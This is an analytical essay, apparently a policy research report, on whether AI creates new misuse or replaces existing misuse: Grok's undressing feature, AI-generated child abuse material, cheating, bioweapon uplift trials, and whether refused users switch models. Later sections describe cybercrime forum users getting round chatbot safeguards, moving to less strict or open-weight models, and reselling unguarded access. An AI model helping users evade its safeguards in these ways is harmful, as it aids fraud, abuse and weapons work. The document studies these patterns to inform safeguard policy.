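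It is less clear how much Grok added to the misuse already possible with existing undressing apps. Those apps had removed the need for skill years earlier, so anyone determined to make a fake nude could already do so. Grok let everyone on a large platform do it without finding and installing an app. Users could also see others making such requests, and the tool may have seemed acceptable because a well-known company provided it. The large number of requests within days suggests that these smaller obstacles had been stopping many people.

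Some people may have switched from undressing apps to Grok. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know whether use of the apps fell when X introduced the feature and rose again when X restricted it. The rise could leave out some of the people who switched, because Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs and they could have stayed with Grok.

Undressing apps have since become harder to find. ISD easily found them in both app stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June. Surveys covering the rest of 2026 could show whether fewer people now make fake nudes. Thorn's latest survey ended too early to show this, four weeks before the Grok feature appeared.

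### Does synthetic abuse material protect children?

Some people argue that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could reduce harm if offenders use it instead of material made by abusing children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, publishes the most detailed figures. The table combines numbers from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

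| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of abuse material, with or without AI | 291,730 | 312,030 |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 |

These figures imply that AI still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600 while videos multiplied, so some of the videos may have replaced older kinds of AI material. The AI videos were also more extreme. Jacques (2026) writes in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65 percent were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of videos made without AI. In October 2026 the IWF reported finding more AI images between January and June than in all of 2025.

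Reports without AI material rose by about 20,000, so the figures show no sign that AI material is displacing the rest. But displacement would be hard to detect at this stage, because AI material appeared in only about one report in 640. Even if every such report had replaced another, the number of reports without AI material would have been only slightly lower. The number of reports also depends on how hard analysts look.

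Supporters of the substitution argument often cite Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011), *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*. The country legalised pornography after communist rule ended in 1989, and for years afterwards possessing child abuse material was not a crime. Recorded child sexual abuse fell significantly in those years. The researchers pointed to similar falls in Denmark and Japan, and suggested that some potential offenders might use artificial material instead of abusing children.

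This is weak evidence for such an important claim. The end of communism also changed the police, the courts, family life and people's willingness to report crimes, and any of these could have altered the figures. National crime rates also don't show whether the people who viewed the material would otherwise have abused a child. The studies of broadband and sex crime had better comparison groups, but their results still conflict.

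Even if some viewers did switch to AI material, this might not prevent much abuse. A huge amount of older material is already in circulation, and the abuse it records has already happened. Switching would prevent new abuse only if the viewer's demand would have led someone else to commit it, or if he would have committed it himself.

AI material also harms real children. The videos often show recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) adds that the volume of material is overwhelming investigators. Officers who spend time trying to identify AI-generated children have less time to find real victims. Total harm could therefore rise even if AI material kept some offenders from abusing children.

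### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was already common in American high schools. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) reports that about 64 percent of more than 70,000 students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 admitted cheating on a test. Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, cites research in which more than 80 percent of students had cheated in some way.

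Lee, Pope and colleagues already had survey data from three high schools from before ChatGPT's release, and they surveyed the same schools again afterwards. Their results, in *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), suggested that cheating had remained fairly stable overall, although some types changed more than others. Spector (2023), who interviewed the researchers for *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, described cheating as about the same or slightly lower.

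If the share of students who cheat stayed the same, ChatGPT did not create many new cheaters in those schools. But these results came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when many students had barely tried it. By late 2025, 73 percent of the American teenagers in Thorn's survey had used an AI chatbot.

The share of students who cheat is also a poor measure of how much each student cheats. A student who copied one worksheet in a month and a student who had a chatbot write every essay both count as one cheater. Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It* quotes two brothers in high school who believe that cheating has become more common and now affects more kinds of assignment. Their impressions are not strong evidence, but a survey that only counts cheaters could miss the change they describe.

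Students may also lie in surveys, even anonymous ones. Surveys from before and after ChatGPT can still be compared if students lie equally often in both, but not if students use a chatbot in ways their teachers forbid and don't think of this as cheating. Newer surveys don't solve these problems. For example, the figure in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (Sarat, 2026) can't be compared with the older figures for high schools.

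### What British universities caught

British university records seem to show replacement more directly. The Guardian asked 155 universities for figures on proven misconduct, and 131 replied, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) reports that proven AI cases rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24. Early figures suggested a rate of about 7.5 the following year, according to The News International's *Thousands of UK students caught cheating using AI* (2025).

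Ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and the newspaper projected a further fall to about 8.5. If plagiarism would otherwise have stayed at 19, the replacement ratio for 2023–24 was 3.8/5.1, or about 0.75. The ratio would be 1.4 on the projected figures, which would mean total misconduct had fallen.

These ratios apply only to students who were caught, and universities catch the two kinds of cheating at very different rates. Software can match copied text to its source. DESIblitz quotes Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, as saying that AI use is much harder to confirm and that the recorded cases are the "tip of the iceberg". In a test published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written exam answers at their own university, and markers failed to flag 94 percent of them.

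The Guardian's figures are good evidence that some students changed their method, but they don't show whether the total amount of cheating rose or fell. Suppose 100 students plagiarize their essays and a university catches 50 of them. The next year, all 100 use a chatbot instead, 300 previously honest students join them, and the university catches one in ten of the 400. It records 40 AI cases and no plagiarism, so misconduct appears to have fallen by a fifth when it has quadrupled.

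Some students who cheat with AI may otherwise have used essay mills, companies that write students' work for a fee. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?* (Newton, 2018) reviewed surveys going back to 1978 and found that, on average, 3.5 percent of students admitted paying someone to do their work. In surveys from 2014 onwards, the figure was almost 16 percent. A chatbot does much the same job for little or nothing, so these students had an obvious reason to switch.

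Essay mills' sales figures would show how many students switched to AI, but the mills have little reason to publish them. The nearest evidence comes from Chegg, an American homework-help company, which told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Many of those customers may have wanted legitimate help, so this is only indirect evidence that AI replaced existing cheating. Neither Chegg's accounts nor an essay mill's would include a student who uses a free chatbot but would never have paid for an essay.

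### Why the answers differ

AI had far more room to increase the number of people who make or share fake nudes than the number who cheat. If 64 of every 100 students already cheat, getting all the others to cheat would increase the number of cheaters by only 56 percent. If two in 100 adults would make or share a fake nude with older software, that number could grow fiftyfold before it included every adult. AI can still greatly increase the amount of cheating, but mostly by leading students who already cheat to do it more.

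Before AI, cheating was also easier than making fake sexual images. A student could copy a friend's homework in minutes and get much the same mark as with a chatbot, while someone who wanted a fake nude had to learn photo editing or find a person willing to make it. Many people who now use undressing apps would have lost interest first, especially those acting on a dare or brief curiosity.

Disapproval still keeps most people from making fake nudes. In Thorn's first survey, 84 percent of young people said that such images harm the person shown. But Turner describes a British survey of 1,700 people in which one in four saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it. The tools now require almost no skill, so anything that makes using them seem normal could lead many more people to make these images.

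Disapproval of cheating was already weaker, and what counts as cheating is less clear. Pope told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that schools never treated help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and that students wonder why ChatGPT should be different. Most people who cheat only because of AI may do so in these unclear cases. People in the die-roll experiments also lied more when a machine did the reporting.

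## Could AI lead to mass-casualty attacks that would not otherwise be tried?

Biological and chemical attacks that kill large numbers of people are so rare that AI has almost no existing misuse of this kind to replace, unlike fraud or cheating at school, which are common. In the past 50 years, no private group or individual is known to have killed even 100 people with a biological weapon. If AI enabled a mass-casualty attack, nearly all of the deaths would be ones that would not have happened otherwise. A few attackers made capable by AI could therefore cause more harm than everything else AI adds to this kind of misuse.

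There have been too few mass-casualty attacks for researchers to compare those before and after chatbots arrived. Instead, they test whether AI makes people better at some of the tasks an attack requires.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers randomly give novices either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and judges score both groups on the same written or harmless task. The internet group provides the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

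Uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that AI has created a new capability. But the same ratio can come from very different starting points. Going from one success in a million attempts to five is a fivefold uplift, and so is going from 10 percent to 50 percent.

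The comparison also depends on the internet group not using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can easily break the rules. Either problem would make the measured uplift too small.

### Plans on paper

In the first trials, participants planned or researched an attack on paper. OpenAI and the American research institute RAND published results in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic's trials in 2025 gave higher ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the figures in the table.

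| Trial | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024: plan an attack | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024: research tasks, with GPT-4 | 100 people | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, early 2025: draft a plan to acquire a weapon | Not given | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025: same kind of task | Not given | Sonnet 3.7: 1.5; Sonnet 4: 1.7; Opus 4: 2.5 (only Opus 4 significant) |
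| Anthropic, November 2025: reconstruct a virus | Not given | Sonnet 3.7: 1.32; Opus 4: 1.82; Opus 4.5: 1.97 |

Sonnet 3.7 appears three times, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. The model was the same, so the differences must come from the task, the participants or chance. An apparent rise from one model to the next could have the same causes. Anterola and colleagues object similarly to developers' figures, which come from small samples and have no confidence intervals.

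Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine published tests of harmful uses of AI, eight of them about biological, chemical or similar weapons. They found inadequate samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Four of the nine gave no sample size, and two others had only eight or ten people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting any effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study from 2025, instead recommends describing in detail how AI changes what novices do, and argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for these studies. Such a description can explain why people fail, but it can't support a claim that AI makes little difference.

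Two more trials have appeared since the review. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems and up to 13 hours for the hardest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and novices with AI beat those scores on three. The novices did not get the most out of the models, which often did better alone.

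The other trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), was much larger and found less uplift. It randomly assigned 527 teams to three groups, and experts scored their work without knowing which group had produced it. The tasks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Overall uplift stayed below the study's threshold for concern, though uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it. Biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. The null result can't be put down to a small sample, but it does depend on where the researchers set the threshold.

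The two results may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people answered correctly, and someone can answer many biology questions correctly without being able to make a workable plan.

### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests also don't measure physical laboratory work. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A METR researcher worked with Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, to test whether novices could use such knowledge in a laboratory.

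*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI for the other 76, four of whom later admitted using it occasionally.

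Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

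AI seems to have helped with some steps. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

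Three such tasks in a row would give an uplift of nearly three if AI helped equally with each and success at one were independent of success at the others. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, perhaps partly because AI helped much less with some tasks than others. It gave clear instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices couldn't tell they were wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

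These results are a poor guide to the worst case in late 2026. The models are more than a year old, and users have had time to learn how to get better help. On the other hand, the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and did not test acquiring materials or combining the tasks into one project, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

### Where developers place their newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a known type of weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached that level but says it is hard to be sure. At the higher level, the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic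 judges it can't yet do this.

Anthropic has been less confident about that second judgment since its previous model, Mythos 5, which it thought could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". When it announced its newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it kept strong biology safeguards on the public version, Fable, and offered Mythos to approved organisations.

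Developers can give an AI system a high risk rating before any trial has shown that novices can build a weapon with its help. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology in 2025 as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Developers who wait for proof before adding safeguards could act too late, so the ratings are better evidence of developers' caution than of how many attacks AI will add.

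The September evidence was mostly expert opinion. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way. Such impressions may be unreliable. During Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

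Testers also found that Mythos 5.1 made overly optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors more often. AI may therefore be more dangerous when used by a trained scientist than by a novice, even if the novice's score improves by a larger multiple.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower trial, which compared novices using a model called Beam with novices using an existing rival, Kimi K3. Those with Beam scored lower, but the sample was small and one outlier had a large influence. The report concludes that neither model offers a novice material help, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much either model helped.

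### Who has tried, and what happened

None of these trials measures how many people want to cause mass death, or whether AI would lead a would-be killer to switch from guns or bombs to biological or chemical weapons.

The best-known group to want such weapons was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war. It had scientists, a lot of money and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to spread biological agents, with no known deaths. It also made nerve gas, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more needed treatment.

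Aum shows that a group can want to kill on a huge scale and fail because it lacks the skill. Its members failed even though they had years to learn and could test what they made, so good written advice might not be enough. Even Aum's motives were not always apocalyptic. The Matsumoto attack targeted judges in a land dispute, and the subway attack was meant to disrupt an expected police raid.

Two American cases had more limited aims. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the army's biodefence laboratory, so he already had skills and access that a chatbot could not have given him.

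Together, these attacks killed fewer than 30 people. A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. Someone who simply wants to kill many people has usually had easier ways to do it than biological weapons.

This record is too short to show how likely such attacks are. If an attack that killed at least 100 people had a 6 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years. Attempts that ended after a few failed experiments may also never have been discovered.

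In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases from that year in which people had used Claude for biological research that could help produce weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers, and Anthropic banned their accounts. But Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell whether the work was hostile or legitimate. The cases don't establish that AI created any new attackers.

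The same report's evidence on conventional weapons is clearer. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. It was already building weapons, so any harm AI adds would come from intensifying that work.

Several states probably also maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to a 2026 American intelligence assessment cited by Anthropic. These states already employ specialists, so AI could speed up their work without being the reason the programmes began.

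### When an attacker switches weapons

Suppose that, with AI, a man has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, and that he kills nobody if he fails. The expected toll is 100 deaths. How many of those deaths AI adds depends on what he would have done without it.

| Without AI, he would have | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Added deaths |
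|---|---|---|---|
| Made no attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shot and killed 10 people | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Tried the same biological attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Killed 150 people with a truck bomb | 150 | 100 | −50 |

Suppose AI leads a man who would have killed ten people with a gun to attempt a weapon that would kill 10,000 instead. If his chance of success is 1 in 100, the switch will probably save ten lives, but it raises expected deaths from 10 to 100. It would reduce expected deaths only if his chance of success were below 1 in 1,000.

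The attempt could also expose him, because buying equipment and practising for months gives the police, suppliers and neighbours more chances to notice him than buying a gun would. A chatbot that encourages an incompetent attacker to try something difficult might therefore save lives. Relying on this would be reckless, since nobody knows his true chance of success and underestimating it could lead to thousands of deaths.

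The larger an attack's possible death toll, the less it matters whether the attacker would otherwise have carried out a conventional attack. A 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths. If the attacker would otherwise have shot ten people, the net increase is still 9,990. Replacement makes a large difference only when the new attack is so unlikely to work, or would kill so few people, that its expected deaths are close to those from the conventional attack.

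There is little direct evidence on whether AI would lead groups to try mass-casualty attacks. Terrorists turned to kidnapping and other attacks after airports installed metal detectors, so some groups change methods when their options change. Aum Shinrikyo moved most of its effort from biological to chemical weapons after early failures with biological ones. This suggests that it cared about what worked, and that better help with biology might have kept it focused on biological weapons. But a group that wants publicity or political concessions may not want to release a disease that spreads to its own supporters.

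### Is skill or intent the main obstacle?

Those who worry most about AI think a lack of skill has prevented attacks that some people would otherwise carry out, and Aum is their best example. Models have also improved since the laboratory trial, which stopped after eight weeks, whereas an attacker who fails can try again. Because the possible death toll is so high, even a small rise in the chance of success could add more expected deaths than all past attacks caused.

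The counterargument is that skill at a few laboratory tasks is only part of what an attacker needs. Anterola and colleagues describe large gains in information, but low and uncertain gains across the whole process. A person who can't obtain materials or keep a project secret for months may fail however good the advice is. Developers' safeguards add another obstacle, although Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the safety filters off.

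Sceptics argue that intent is scarcer than skill. Many thousands of biologists have long known far more than a novice with a chatbot, and almost none have used that knowledge to kill. Most people who commit mass murder use simple methods. If hardly anyone wants to use a biological weapon, giving more people the skill should add few attacks.

But biologists differ from the general population. They spend years in training, work among colleagues who might notice something odd, and have careers to lose. There are also far fewer of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if they could. Among 100,000 trained biologists, there would probably be none. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, there would be about 100. So the rarity of attacks by experts is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone had their skills, though it is better evidence about what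 AI adds while novices still struggle in the laboratory.

Expert forecasts fall between these positions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected obstacles other than laboratory skill to keep the risk from rising in proportion. However, their predictions for the original trial were far too high for both groups. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

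## If one AI model refuses, does the misuse move to another?

Some misuse does move to another model, but how much depends mainly on how determined the user is. Critics of safeguards, the measures a company takes to stop its AI system from helping with misuse, often argue that a user who is refused will just switch to a different model. If they are right, safeguards subject honest users to needless refusals without protecting victims.

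For a user to do the same harm with another model, four things have to be true:

1. Another model exists that would help him about as well.
2. He knows about it or can find it.
3. Switching costs him little in money, time or risk.
4. He still wants to go ahead once he has switched.

Each of the four premises may hold for most people even if most people would not move to another model. If each held for 80 percent of users, independently of the others, only 41 percent would move. In practice, the premises tend to hold for the same people. A professional fraudster probably knows the alternatives, can pay for them and will still want the money next week. If each premise held for 95 percent of professionals, 81 percent would move. The same refusal could stop most casual users but few professionals.

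No experiment has tested what criminals do when they lose access to AI models, but police have repeatedly cut off criminals' access to other online services.

### Closing attack-for-hire sites

A booter is a website that floods a target with internet traffic for a customer, until the target's connection or website stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer needs almost no technical skill. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. They are similar to a novice who relies on a chatbot, because they depend on a tool they couldn't build and rival sites offer much the same thing.

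In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks recorded by decoy computers that booters tried to use, and compared the counts with the usual trend and seasonal pattern. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used four sets of attack data to study later police operations. The last column of the table shows each fall in attacks multiplied by its duration.

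| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | 2.4 at most |
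| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant fall | – | – |

Even the longest disruption prevented only about four weeks' worth of attacks, or 8 percent of a year's total. The true figures may be lower. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their December 2022 estimate as an upper limit. Some customers may also have only postponed their attacks, since in one data set attacks had climbed past their earlier level by February 2023. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found that the December 2018 operation reduced attacks only temporarily.

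But attacks did fall, which wouldn't have happened if every customer had switched at once. About half of all working booters stayed open in December 2022, including the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. Customers therefore had good alternatives throughout, but many took weeks to switch or gave up.

Visits to the seized sites help explain the delay. Vu and colleagues hosted the warning page that replaced these sites, so they could see who arrived and where they went next. Of about 653,000 internet addresses, 75 percent tried only one seized site, so only a quarter clearly knew of more than one booter. Some of the rest may have gone straight to a booter that police had missed, and one person can appear under several addresses.

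Operators adapted faster than their customers did. Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. But the sites that returned after the first operation drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. The number of attacks recovered anyway, probably because new, smaller booters opened and customers eventually found them.

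The HackForums closure had the longest effect in the table, although it didn't shut down any booters. It removed the place where many customers found and compared them, which suggests that knowing the alternatives matters a great deal. Arrests in the two months before the closure may have contributed to the fall.

How hard it is to switch also matters. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11 percent of one booter's PayPal customers began paying it in Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have gone to a rival that accepted a more convenient form of payment.

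### Warnings to young people

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal. They didn't make booters harder to use, so the campaign was mainly a test of whether people would still want to use them after seeing the warning.

Attacks grew in both Britain and the United States during 2017. While the adverts ran, growth stopped in Britain and sped up in the United States. On a common index, the slope of the trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 in Britain and rose from 5.3 to 6.8 in the United States. These figures are based on where victims are, not attackers, but Collier and colleagues think the two are usually in the same country.

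The effect may also have come from fear of punishment, because a British court had sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a booter days before the adverts began. The effect faded soon after the adverts stopped, and Vu and colleagues report that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

An AI model's refusal also comes just as people are about to act, and some may reconsider. But the adverts warned people that they could get into trouble with the police, and a refusal without that warning may have less effect.

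The NCA later set up fake booters, which told people who registered that the police ran them. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the wider aim was to make customers worry that the next site they joined might be a trap. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but nobody knows how many visitors they led to give up. People who leave a well-known chatbot for an unfamiliar one have a similar worry, because they can't be sure who runs it.

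### Drug markets recovered faster

Closures did much less to disrupt online markets for drugs and other illegal goods. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used Bitcoin records to study 24 closures. Police raids caused some of them, but in half the cases the operators had run off with their customers' money. Total trade across all the markets recovered within nine days on average, and three days in the typical case.

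In the first week, about 66 percent of the users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. The users who moved had traded a median of $3,883, compared with $387 for those who didn't, so trade could recover even though many small users disappeared. The closures may not have stopped those small users, because 38 percent of all users in the data made only one transaction, and many might never have come back anyway.

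Drug buyers and sellers probably moved faster because they were more committed and better informed. To use these markets, they had to install software such as Tor, which hides a user's location, and obtain Bitcoin. They could also check specialist websites to see which markets were still open. By contrast, none of the visits to the seized booters came through Tor, and only about 2 percent came through other services known to hide a visitor's address.

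### What people do when an AI model refuses

Members of the cybercrime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied had some early success getting around chatbots' safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many recommended DeepSeek, a Chinese model that they found less strict than American ones, or turned to running open-weight models on their own computers. The models they ran themselves were slower, needed powerful equipment and produced much worse results.

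The alternatives were therefore not equivalent for most of the period that Hughes and colleagues studied. They conclude that safeguards made misuse hard enough to hold back novices and limit large-scale misuse, but could not stop motivated attackers.

Switching could also cost money. In 2023 one forum member offered to make fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track these prices to see how well safeguards work, since people have little reason to pay for something a free tool will do. Prices would also depend on how many people wanted the images. In 2026 the forums filled with scammers selling fake access to Claude, so buyers risked paying for nothing.

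Safeguards had less effect on skilled users, partly because many of their requests looked harmless. Someone running an illegal business may only want help with an ordinary website or routine code. A model has no obvious reason to refuse these requests, so the user doesn't need to switch to another model.

The forum posts show that safeguards frustrated people, but not how many gave up. Those who lost interest would probably have stopped posting, so the evidence may overstate how many kept trying. AI companies also have incomplete evidence. A company that bans a user may notice if he returns with a new account, but it can't see what he does with a rival's model or an open-weight one.

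Users occasionally reveal what they did after a model refused to help. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that the model had refused. He later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The refusal didn't stop the misuse, but he seems to have been doing this for his job, so he had a stronger reason to continue than most people whose requests are refused.

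By autumn 2026, hackers clearly had good alternatives to a model that refused them, since the attackers the NCSC observed were using cheap open-weight models or resold access to commercial ones. Martin reports that the agency named six hacking programs that attackers could combine with such models and said that "different tools come and go", so attackers who lost one tool could switch to another.

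Martin's report doesn't establish that the attackers chose open-weight models to avoid safeguards. They may have chosen them because the models were cheap or because no company could watch what they did. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers preferred commercial models, although stolen access might just have been cheaper.

### One company or the whole industry

Critics of safeguards often confuse whether one company's restraint reduces harm today with whether restraint by every company would. Suppose three companies offer equally good models, and 100 fraudsters use each one. If the first company's model starts refusing and 80 of its fraudsters move to the other two, the refusals have stopped only 20 people from using any of the three models. Either of the other companies could make the same calculation and conclude that safeguards are hardly worth adding.

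But if all three models refuse, none of the 300 fraudsters can get help from a leading model by switching companies. They have to use something worse, go back to working by hand or stop. Each company may be right that its own refusals achieve little, even if refusals by all of them would achieve a lot.

The booter operations fit this pattern. Seizing Webstresser alone prevented less than a week's worth of attacks, while the broader operation in December 2018 prevented about three weeks' worth. The 2022 operation seized 48 booters, more than in 2018, but apparently achieved less, perhaps because the two largest survived, whereas in 2018 the FBI had closed two of the three largest. A wide agreement among AI companies might likewise achieve little if the maker of one of the best models did not join.

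One company's refusal can still reduce misuse when alternatives exist. Many of the people who made sexualized images with Grok had evidently not bothered to find an undressing app. If X had blocked requests for such images from the start, some people would have gone to those apps, but probably far from all of them.

Restraint across the industry also works better if it starts early. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers at any time, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A later agreement could therefore limit only newer open-weight models.

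### The gap between guarded and unguarded models

If a user will readily switch models, a refusal can prevent only the extra harm he would do with the best guarded model compared with the best unguarded one. Suppose a fraudster would steal $5,000 a month by hand, $8,000 with the best open-weight model, and $10,000 with the best guarded model if it didn't refuse. AI could add $5,000 a month to his thefts, but even a perfect safeguard on the guarded model would prevent only $2,000 of that, because he could still steal the other $3,000 with the open-weight model.

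A refusal can prevent much more if some people give up:

Harm prevented = (people who stop × harm each would have done) + (people who switch × gap)

If 100 such fraudsters would steal $1 million a month between them, and 30 stop while 70 switch to the open-weight model, the refusals prevent $300,000 of theft a month from the first group and $140,000 from the second. If open-weight models then catch up completely, the refusals prevent only the $300,000. The $300,000 is probably too high, because people who give up easily would usually have stolen less than the others.

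The best unguarded model can be a company's own leading model, rather than an open-weight one, if a reseller offers it without working safeguards. For the reseller's customers, there is then no gap in capability between guarded and unguarded models. To preserve that gap, a company has to control who uses its model as well as what the model refuses.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. An older open-weight model may write a romance scammer's messages about as well as the newest commercial model, so the commercial model's refusal would barely slow down a professional scammer. The gap is likely to be larger for abilities that models have only just gained, such as breaking into well-defended networks.

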